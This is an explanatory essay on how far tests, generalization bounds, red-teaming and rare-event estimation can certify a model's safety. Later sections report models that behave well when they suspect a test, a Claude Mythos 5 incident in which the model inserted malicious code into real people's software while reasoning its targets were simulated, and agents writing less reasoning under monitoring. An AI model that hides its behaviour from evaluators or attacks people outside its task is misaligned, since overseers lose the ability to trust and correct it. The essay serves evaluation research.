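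Their own method, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer and rounds it to 2 bits. A judge with 32 layers then needs 64 bits, plus 16 for a shared scale that turns the rounded numbers back into weights, for a total of 80. Giving each layer its own scale would raise the total to 576 bits. The full description also includes a few extra items, such as the random seed. Choosing the best of several versions is allowed if the description records the choice, which takes at most 5 bits for the versions they compared and would take 10 for a thousand versions.

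| Dataset | Labeled examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

Each range covers the five judges, and the certified errors are upper bounds with 95% confidence. On BeaverTails they are less than two percentage points above the measured errors, which is unusually tight for this field. The bounds for standard LoRA were vacuous for every judge on every dataset.

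The last column shows that standard LoRA makes fewer mistakes than LoRA-GT, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points on BeaverTails. A developer who wants a bound of this kind therefore has to accept a somewhat worse judge.

Even the best certified error, 0.169, allows about one wrong judgment in six. It also combines two kinds of mistakes, approving an unsafe response and blocking a safe one. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of only 5%. A developer who mainly worries about unsafe responses being approved would need a separate bound on that error.

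The bound also requires that the original judge did not learn from the sample. Lamb and colleagues used published datasets and say they are not aware of any that were in the judges' training data. If one was, the certificate for that dataset would be invalid.

The paper counts changes to "the generator, decoding configuration, system prompt, or prompt distribution" as distribution shift, which "remains beyond the scope of this work". The generator is the model whose responses the judge checks, so the guarantee no longer applies once that model is upgraded. The developer can compute a new certificate with one pass over a labeled sample from the new conditions. The distribution may include attacks, and Egida consists entirely of attempts to get around a model's safety training. But the certificate then bounds only the average error on attacks drawn at random from the same distribution as the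 sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that fools the judge.

### Bounds for prompts, reinforcement learning and unmodified networks

Description length can also measure the complexity of a prompt. Madras and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for the best instruction for detecting hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model assigns to each instruction, which favors natural wording. With an uninformative prior, a handwritten instruction had an error bound of 198%, although its measured error was 14.5%. The best result came from a search that minimized the bound, using a prior that mentioned the task. It found "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 46.8% and a measured error of 11.2%. This bound is far above the measured error, but each instruction was tried on at most 160 examples.

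Until 2026, no comparable bounds existed for large language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that passed. One difficulty is that a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats the random numbers behind this variation as part of the input. Once they are fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the answer, so a version of the counting argument applies.

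The bound depends on the final model, not on how it was produced, so Zhu and colleagues first trained large "teacher" models without limiting their description length. They then trained "student" models with far fewer parameters to imitate the teachers, and rounded those parameters to five levels. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their descriptions were on average 14,796 times shorter.

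Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a model with 4 billion weights in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 439,000 to 2.5 million training tasks in each area. The bounds guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 percentage points below what the students achieved and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. This is good evidence that the models learned something that carries over to new tasks of the same kind. However, the bounds "apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution", and Zhu and colleagues note that models in use are often orders of magnitude larger than the ones they tested.

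A developer may not want to replace a good network with a simplified one just to get a bound. Bazinet and colleagues offer a way around this. They train a simple surrogate that has a tight bound, then measure how often the original network disagrees with it. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

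If the surrogate's error is at most 4% and the two networks disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the original's error is at most 7%. Measuring disagreement requires only unlabeled inputs. The method gave non-vacuous bounds for unmodified image and text networks, including GPT-2.

Some of their surrogates rely on *sample compression*, which works for rules that depend on only a few training examples. The fan is an extreme case because its switch setting depends only on the lowest temperature labeled "on". The other 2,999 examples did not affect the setting, so they serve almost as a separate test.

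### A perfect bound would still limit only an average

For decades, the main complaint about generalization bounds was that they were too loose. This is becoming less of a problem, but even a tight bound covers only an average over one distribution.

Suppose a generalization bound always equaled the true error rate. The classifier that misreads only snow-covered stop signs, which make up one in 10,000 test pictures, would have a bound of 0.01% but would still misread every such sign. The bound for the network *g*, which fails on a single hidden picture, would exceed the original classifier's by at most the probability of that picture.

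Storing a hidden failure can loosen a network's compression bound, but the looser bound does not reveal that the failure exists. The network *g*, for example, has to store its hidden picture, which takes up to 8,192 bits (1,024 pixels of 8 bits each), so its description is longer and its bound is looser. A short description does not rule out a failure either, since the fan's rule is very simple and still fails just above *c*.

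The objection is weaker still for fine-tuned models. Lamb and colleagues explain that their certificates measure the complexity of the changes made by fine-tuning, not of the whole judge. If the original judge already had a secret phrase that made it approve any response, the phrase would add nothing to the 80 bits. The certificate would still be true, because it assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the sample, where the phrase would be rare or absent.

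### When is a held-out test set better?

A developer who wants to know how often one particular network fails can usually use an easier method: set some labeled examples aside, train the network on the rest, and test it once on the held-out examples. These examples had no influence on the choice of network, so |*H*| is 1 and ln|*H*| is 0. The gap is then √(ln(1/δ)/2n), however many weights the network has.

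| Networks that training could choose from | Examples needed for a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One, fixed before the test | 150 |
| 2^80 | 2,900 |
| 2^(16 billion) | 550 billion |

Held-out tests also work better when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues show that, given labeled tasks from a new distribution that were not used to choose the model, the description-length term drops out of their bound, leaving an ordinary test on the new distribution.

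The developer can't train on the held-out examples, which is a drawback when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues compared held-out testing with PAC-Bayes certificates. When they held out only a tiny share of the data, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter, by up to 0.27 on Egida. The held-out test became as tight when they set aside about 10% of the two smallest datasets, or about 1% of Aegis. Ten percent of Egida is only 79 examples. On BeaverTails, the two approaches never differed by more than 0.03.

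Lamb and colleagues also point out that a held-out test doesn't show why a network generalizes. Two networks with the same test error get the same bound, even if one has a description a thousand times longer. This is a good reason for researchers to study PAC-Bayes bounds, but it matters less to someone who is deciding whether to use a finished network and can label a few hundred more examples.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

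Objective LM-04 in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024, reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is the company seeking approval for its system. Christensen and colleagues argue that they meet this requirement by checking their collision-avoidance networks at every grid point.

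EASA explains the objective with a bound based on the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of *d* and *n* training examples, the gap is less than √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n). By this formula, keeping the gap below 0.1 takes about 730 training examples for each unit of *d*, so a family of networks with a VC dimension of one million would need about 730 million.

EASA comments that neural networks often need "an unreasonable amount of training data" before such bounds become small enough to be useful, though it does not rule out that applicants could use sharper ones in the foreseeable future. Until then, it suggests bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity, which require a large test set in addition to the training data. In practice, an applicant can therefore meet LM-04 with a held-out test. EASA warns that if the results lead the applicant to change the data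 or retrain the network, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

EASA considers more than average error. In other objectives of its concept paper, it asks applicants to show that the network is stable across all the conditions it is meant for, including edge cases, and to test it in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for systems that use cameras.

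## What happens when the inputs in use differ from the inputs tested?

A test run with no failures, like a generalization bound, puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the distribution the examples came from. To apply the result to deployment, a developer must also assume something about how much the inputs there differ. When the difference is modest and known, a single number can express that assumption. But an adversary who searches for failures, or a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test, can make the difference so large that the number is useless.

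### The density-ratio rule

Let T(x) be the probability of input x in testing and U(x) its probability in deployment. The density ratio U(x)/T(x) is how many times likelier the input is in deployment, and *M* is the largest value this ratio takes. No U(x) is greater than *M* · T(x), so adding up over all the inputs that fail gives

deployment failure rate = Σ U(x) ≤ M · Σ T(x) = M × test failure rate.

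After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the test failure rate is at most 0.0003. If *M* is 1,000, the developer can say with the same confidence only that the deployment failure rate is at most 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3, or 30%. Lowering the deployment bound to 0.0003 would take 10 million tests without a failure.

The snow example shows that the failure rate in deployment can equal the rule's limit. The classifier that misreads snow-covered stop signs failed on 0.01% of inputs in testing and 20% on winter roads. If the mix of snowy pictures is the same in both settings, each one is 2,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, so the rule gives a limit of 2,000 × 0.01%, or 20%. Someone who doesn't know which inputs cause failures therefore can't safely use a smaller multiple.

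*M* can be large even when the two distributions look alike. Suppose prompts have 1,000 tokens and, independently at each position, one possible token is 1% more likely in deployment than in testing. The prompt made up of all those tokens is then 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as likely in deployment as in testing. Multiplying 0.0003 by 21,000 gives a bound of 630%, which is vacuous. The network may still work well after such a small shift, but the rule can't guarantee it.

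If deployment includes inputs that had no chance of being tested, *M* is infinite. Suppose the testers took all their pictures in summer. For every snowy picture, T(x) is zero and U(x) is positive, so no finite multiple of T(x) reaches U(x). The classifier's failure rate is 0% in testing and 20% in deployment, and testing it on a million more summer pictures would not change either rate.

Tests can still be useful when *M* is infinite if somebody knows how common the new inputs are. If new inputs make up at most 1% of deployment, and every other input is at most ten times as likely there as in testing, the failure rate is at most 10 × 0.0003 + 0.01, or 1.3%. More test runs can't establish either limit, because both depend on which inputs occur in deployment. Importance sampling, which reweights test results by the density ratio, needs the same information.

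### Adding a distance instead of multiplying

A second kind of rule adds a penalty to the test failure rate. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so the deployment failure rate is at most the test failure rate plus this distance. For the snowy roads, the sum is 0.01% + 19.99%, which is 20% again.

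Total variation is very hard to estimate from samples when there are so many possible inputs. A bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, which Srivastava cites as related work, gets around this by considering fewer sets. It applies to any network *h* in a stated class *H*:

deployment error of h ≤ test error of h + D + λ.

*D* is the largest difference, across all pairs of networks in *H*, between how often the two networks disagree in testing and how often they disagree in deployment. Estimating it requires only unlabeled inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of testing and deployment error that any single network in *H* achieves.

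The λ term accounts for the fact that the right answers can change as well as the inputs. If a country gave an existing road sign a new meaning, pictures of it would look the same and *D* would be zero. But a classifier that was right before would now be wrong, so no network could do well under both rules. Measuring λ requires labeled examples from deployment, and a developer who has enough of those can test the network on them directly. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that some network in *H* does well in both testing and deployment.

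Large networks also make *D* useless. *H* may contain one network that always answers "other" and another that answers "stop" on every deployment picture and "other" on every test picture. These two disagree on all deployment pictures and no test pictures, so *D* is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. A class flexible enough to memorize random labels will contain such a pair for almost any two samples of pictures.

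### Two networks that the tests can't tell apart

The rules so far give upper limits on how much worse a network can do in deployment than in testing. Srivastava's theorems instead give a minimum error that every evaluator must make when estimating the risk in deployment.

The first theorem compares a safe network with an unsafe one whose outputs differ only on a trigger set. This set has probability ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. *L* is the difference between the unsafe network's average loss on trigger inputs and its average loss on all others, and it equals 1 if the network fails on every trigger input and nowhere else. The evaluator draws *m* inputs at random from the test distribution and uses the tested network's outputs to estimate its average loss in deployment.

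All *m* draws miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. When that happens, the two networks produce the same record, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. Their true deployment losses differ by at least δ*L*, so an estimate close to one is far from the other. Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two networks, the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

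The argument above would support a 2 in place of the 4. Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses, which weakens the result by a factor of two but doesn't change the conclusion.

For the snowy roads, ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.2 and *L* is 1.

| Random tests | Chance that no test picture shows a snowy sign | Error that any evaluator must make |
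|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.25 percentage points |

The problem therefore goes away once there are enough tests to reach the trigger set. Srivastava calculates that ln(1/η)/ε random tests are enough to hit it at least once with probability 1 − η, where ε is the chance that a single test hits it. If ε is 0.001, a 95% chance requires 2,996 tests and a 99% chance requires 4,606. The 95% calculation is the 3/*n* rule solved for *n*, and it gives about 30,000 tests for the snowy signs. If testing never draws from the trigger set, no finite number of tests is enough.

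Evaluators don't have to draw inputs at random, though. They can pick each one in light of the previous answers. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger set over the input space at random, so that each input belongs to it with probability ε, and the answers to earlier queries give no hint about the next. However cleverly the evaluator chooses, each new query then has a chance of ε of hitting the trigger set, and *m* queries have a chance of at most *m*ε. The minimum error is

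(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker, because it has ε where the other has δ. A trigger set scattered at random has an expected probability of ε under every distribution, including the one in deployment, so it can't be rare in testing and common in use. With ε at 0.001, *L* at 1 and 100 queries, the guaranteed error is only about 0.0002. The theorem does not show that a tester who chooses inputs freely must miss a danger that is common in use. Snow, for example, isn't scattered at random, and a tester who thinks of it will find the classifier's failure with one picture.

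Srivastava also proves that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a network can fail on every input in deployment while no black-box tester with realistic computing power can tell it from a safe one.

These are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary training produces networks with such trigger sets. But they do mean that a developer can't argue from 1,000 clean tests alone that risk in deployment is low. The developer also has to give some reason why no trigger set is rare in testing and common in use.

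The same paper has a more favorable result for white-box analysis. A *probe* is a program that uses a network's internal activations to predict whether the current input is in the trigger set. If the probe is right on 90% of trigger inputs and 95% of other inputs, Srivastava's formula requires about 55,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs to estimate the deployment loss to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula does not include ε.

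That result assumes a good probe, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a probe's accuracy on trigger inputs without already having some of those inputs. It also assumes access to deployment inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a developer who could label such inputs would need only about 740 of them to reach the same precision by plain testing. With the probe, the developer doesn't have to label them, but must then use the test sample to estimate how badly the network does on trigger inputs, and that sample contains few of them.

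### Opponents who search for failures

An opponent searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which nothing in the snow example does. Any program that searches for high-scoring inputs in effect does the same if the score happens to be high where the network is wrong.

The density-ratio rule covers the simplest kind of search. Suppose someone draws 1,000 inputs from the test distribution and submits only the one that makes the network fail, if there is one. Picking the worst of *n* draws makes no input more than *n* times as likely, so *M* is at most 1,000. With a test failure rate of 0.0003, the rule caps the failure rate at 30%, and the actual chance that at least one of the 1,000 draws causes a failure is 26%. A smarter search uses each result to choose the next input and soon reaches inputs that random drawing would practically never produce, so *M* has no useful limit.

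The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It is far stronger than any human, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that an opponent can repeatedly exploit a weakness in it.

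Researchers trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then to surround the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. The original adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. Yet the same adversary loses to human amateurs. A later version of the adversary won even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

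KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not show that it could handle these positions, because ordinary opponents almost never create them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They regard Go as a favorable case for defense because the programs play far better than people, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and human players can easily explain to beginners how to avoid the trap.

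In December 2022, KataGo's developer began the first defense by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, the adversary won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defense.

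For the second defense, the researchers alternated attack and defense for nine rounds so that KataGo could learn from a series of different attacks. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighborhoods and so might evaluate large rings badly. For the third defense, the researchers instead trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

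| Defense | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 network | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
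| The same network | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows a different kind of attack, and the other rows show variants of the old one. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to beat one ring attack could still lose to another. Even the original adversary, which had never played the vision transformer before, won 2.5% of their games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

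The defenses made successful attacks harder, and several attacks became much less effective when the defending program searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. None of their three defenses came close to that. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't establish whether current Go programs have the same weakness. They do show that a network can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a weak opponent who exploits a specific flaw.

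### Models that recognize a test

A language model can create a gap between testing and deployment without any opponent. Suppose a model behaves safely on inputs that look like tests and unsafely on inputs that look like real use. The second group is then its trigger set. If the model never mistakes a test for real use, ε is zero, and Srivastava's first bound stays at δ*L*/4 no matter how many tests the evaluator runs.

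A model would have to recognize tests very reliably to hide its misbehavior from testers. If it mistakes one test in 100 for real use and misbehaves every time it does, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. Testers can also raise this error rate, ε, by making tests look more like real use.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, described several trends that could weaken oversight. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

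The model considered whether it was being tested in nearly every run of that test. The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or how often it considers the question in real use. If it also did so in 96% of its ordinary work, raising the question would not help it tell tests from real use. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaved any better because of its suspicion.

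Separate evidence suggests that suspicion can affect what models do. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations to check whether it treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the result that 43% of audit transcripts scored above the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

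That comes closer to a measurement of changed behavior, but it doesn't show in which direction the behavior changed or by how much. cheema's complaint that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either seems fair. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or take more liberties because it thinks nothing is real. To measure the effect, evaluators would have to compare the model's behavior on the same tasks with and without the suspicion.

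There is a dispute about an incident in July 2026. During an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

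Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. Test results alone can't show which explanation is right, since both predict good behavior in tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the setting was simulated. A model that misbehaves because it wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated could make the same mistake in real use. Good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence, since a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may stop when it no longer thinks so.

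Evaluators often learn that a model believes it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down may also be able to recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

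### What a search for failures proves

*Red-teaming* means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, either by hand or with another program. Any failure it finds disproves the universal claim, however strange the input is.

When a red team finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a network has a certain kind of failure. If the red team would find such a failure 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search raises the developer's confidence that there is none from 50% to 91%. If the red team would find it 10% of the time, confidence rises to 53%. More money or more prompts help only as far as they raise the chance of finding the failure.

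Experiments in Go show how misleading failed attacks can be. Tseng and colleagues trained three adversaries against a network that had gone through nine rounds of defense. One stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, when it won 4% of its games against the network searching 4,096 positions per move. Another also failed when the network searched deeply. The third won 42% of its games even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move, so someone who had run only the first two would have wrongly concluded that deep search made the network safe.

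In game theory, a player's *exploitability* is how much worse it does against the best possible opponent than perfect play would. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A better attack can raise that bound, but a proof of safety would need an upper bound, which no number of failed attacks can provide.

In adversarial training, the developer retrains the network on the failures that red-teaming found. Repeating the old attacks then shows whether the retraining fixed those failures, but it shows very little about new attacks, because the network has trained on the old ones. The defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but it lost 92% of its games to a retrained version of that adversary. A fairer test uses an attacker who starts afresh against the finished network, with the resources a real opponent would have. If that attacker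 fails, the developer can claim that this method, with this much computing power, did not find a successful attack. That may be enough if real opponents have less computing power and no better methods.

Developers can partly measure how well a red team searches by planting failures and counting how many it finds. The result carries over only if real failures are as easy to find as the planted ones. A red team that quickly finds a planted weakness to snow might never find the single picture that makes *g* fail. And if a model misbehaves only when it classifies its input as real use, a red team whose prompts all look like tests may find nothing, however many it tries.

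## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated in other ways?

A red team can show that a failure exists, but a developer may also want to know how often it would happen. If the rate is once in 10^12 inputs, any practical sample would almost certainly contain no failure, and by the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 3 × 10^12 clean tests. A clean sample of a million inputs looks the same whether the failure rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. In a system that receives a billion inputs a day, the higher rate would produce a failure about every ten days, and the lower one about every 270 million years.

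Researchers have tried to estimate how often these failures occur in three ways: making failures more common and correcting for the increase, extending a curve fitted to ordinary results, and calculating the rate from the network's weights. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing samples.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution chosen to produce many failures. If an input x has probability p(x) in the distribution of interest and q(x) in the sampling distribution, a failure on x gets weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

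Suppose snow-covered stop signs make up one in a billion pictures in a warm country. Testers draw 1,000 pictures from a mixture in which half show such signs. Snowy signs are 500 million times as common in this test as in use, so each failure on one counts as 2 × 10^−9 of a failure. If the classifier fails on 80 of the snowy pictures, the estimated failure rate is 80 × 2 × 10^−9 / 1,000, or 1.6 × 10^−10. Plain sampling would need about six billion pictures to find one such failure.

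This method works only if the testers' distribution produces every important kind of failure often enough to sample. Suppose the classifier also fails on signs with a certain sticker, which make up one in a million pictures in use but one in a billion of those the testers draw. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws misses the stickers and gives an estimated failure rate of 1.6 × 10^−10, although the true rate is about 10^−6. About one run in a million includes a sticker, which has a weight of 1,000 and raises that run's estimate to about 1. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over all possible runs equals the true rate, but a developer usually does only one run.

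### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling still has to find failures, which is sometimes impossible in practice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled 256-bit code, the input's SHA-256 hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for its probability, without finding such an input.

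Activation extrapolation applies the same idea to the numbers inside a network. Wu and Hilton run a model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or output scores, and use that distribution to estimate the probability of values that never occurred. The simplest version fits a bell curve. If a failure requires a score at least seven standard deviations above average, its estimated probability is 1.3 × 10^−12.

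Extrapolation assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose one input in a million gets its score from a bell curve three times as wide. The failure's probability is then about 10^−8, nearly 8,000 times the extrapolated estimate, but a sample of a few thousand inputs would almost never include one of these unusual inputs.

A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and QLD counts how many would produce the rare output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

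### A comparison on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared these methods on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless rare event, in which the model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. Inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. For each model and distribution, they estimated reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method then got roughly 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be of any use.

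Each estimate's score is *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
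| Importance sampling, each token adjusted separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. Both approaches beat plain sampling, though the bell-curve method did so only barely. The random-walk method can find combinations of tokens that work together, which probably explains its lead on the largest model. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, because its independence assumption was wrong.

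These scores make some of the methods look better than they are. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which would make the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They designed a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

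They also added multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might find the tenth of activations closest to producing the target token, search from there for the closest tenth of those, and so on. Nine such stages give a probability of 10^−9. The activations come from a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, so the estimate assumes that this distribution is accurate far from the data.

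On the same benchmark, importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD beat splitting because its errors tend to be overestimates. A developer worried about catastrophes might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

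Even the reference values are imprecise for the smallest probabilities. A probability of 10^−9 is estimated from about four occurrences among the 4.3 billion inputs, so its standard error is 48%. Splitting can also find activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

### Rare answers from chat models

The models in that benchmark always chose their top-ranked token, so only the input was random. A chat model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a single prompt can have a very small chance of producing a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them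 when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. They also mixed in some of the original model's predictions so that any answer it could give could still be sampled. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^−4.

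Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. One paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3. Although 10,000 samples are too few to confirm the lower estimate, the increase shows that a tiny risk on one prompt is weak evidence that similarly worded prompts are also low-risk.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested rarer events against independent reference values. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, without needing any examples of it, and used the copy for importance sampling. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities from 10^−7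 to 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. After training the copy of the smaller model, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the reference value.

Training the copy to produce the event can lead to under-coverage, the same problem as in the sticker example. The copy can mostly produce a few easily found versions of the event and miss others that the original model is more likely to produce. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize the copy for differing too much from the original. They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores texts by changing them a little at a time, but it found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10^−5.

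Importance sampling also has the practical drawback of causing many failures on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For example, an agent could delete a real database during an evaluation.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues tested at most 1,000 prompts and extrapolated to predict how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 would be. For each tested prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behavior in question. They then rescaled the ten highest values and fitted a line to them. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that a line might fit because the tails of very different distributions take one of a few standard shapes under fairly general conditions.

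One forecasting method assumes that the exponent of the highest elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the failure, shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is about 10^−6 among 100 prompts and about 10^−4.8 among 1,000, the factor is 0.8. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then 10^−3.07, or about 1 in 1,200.

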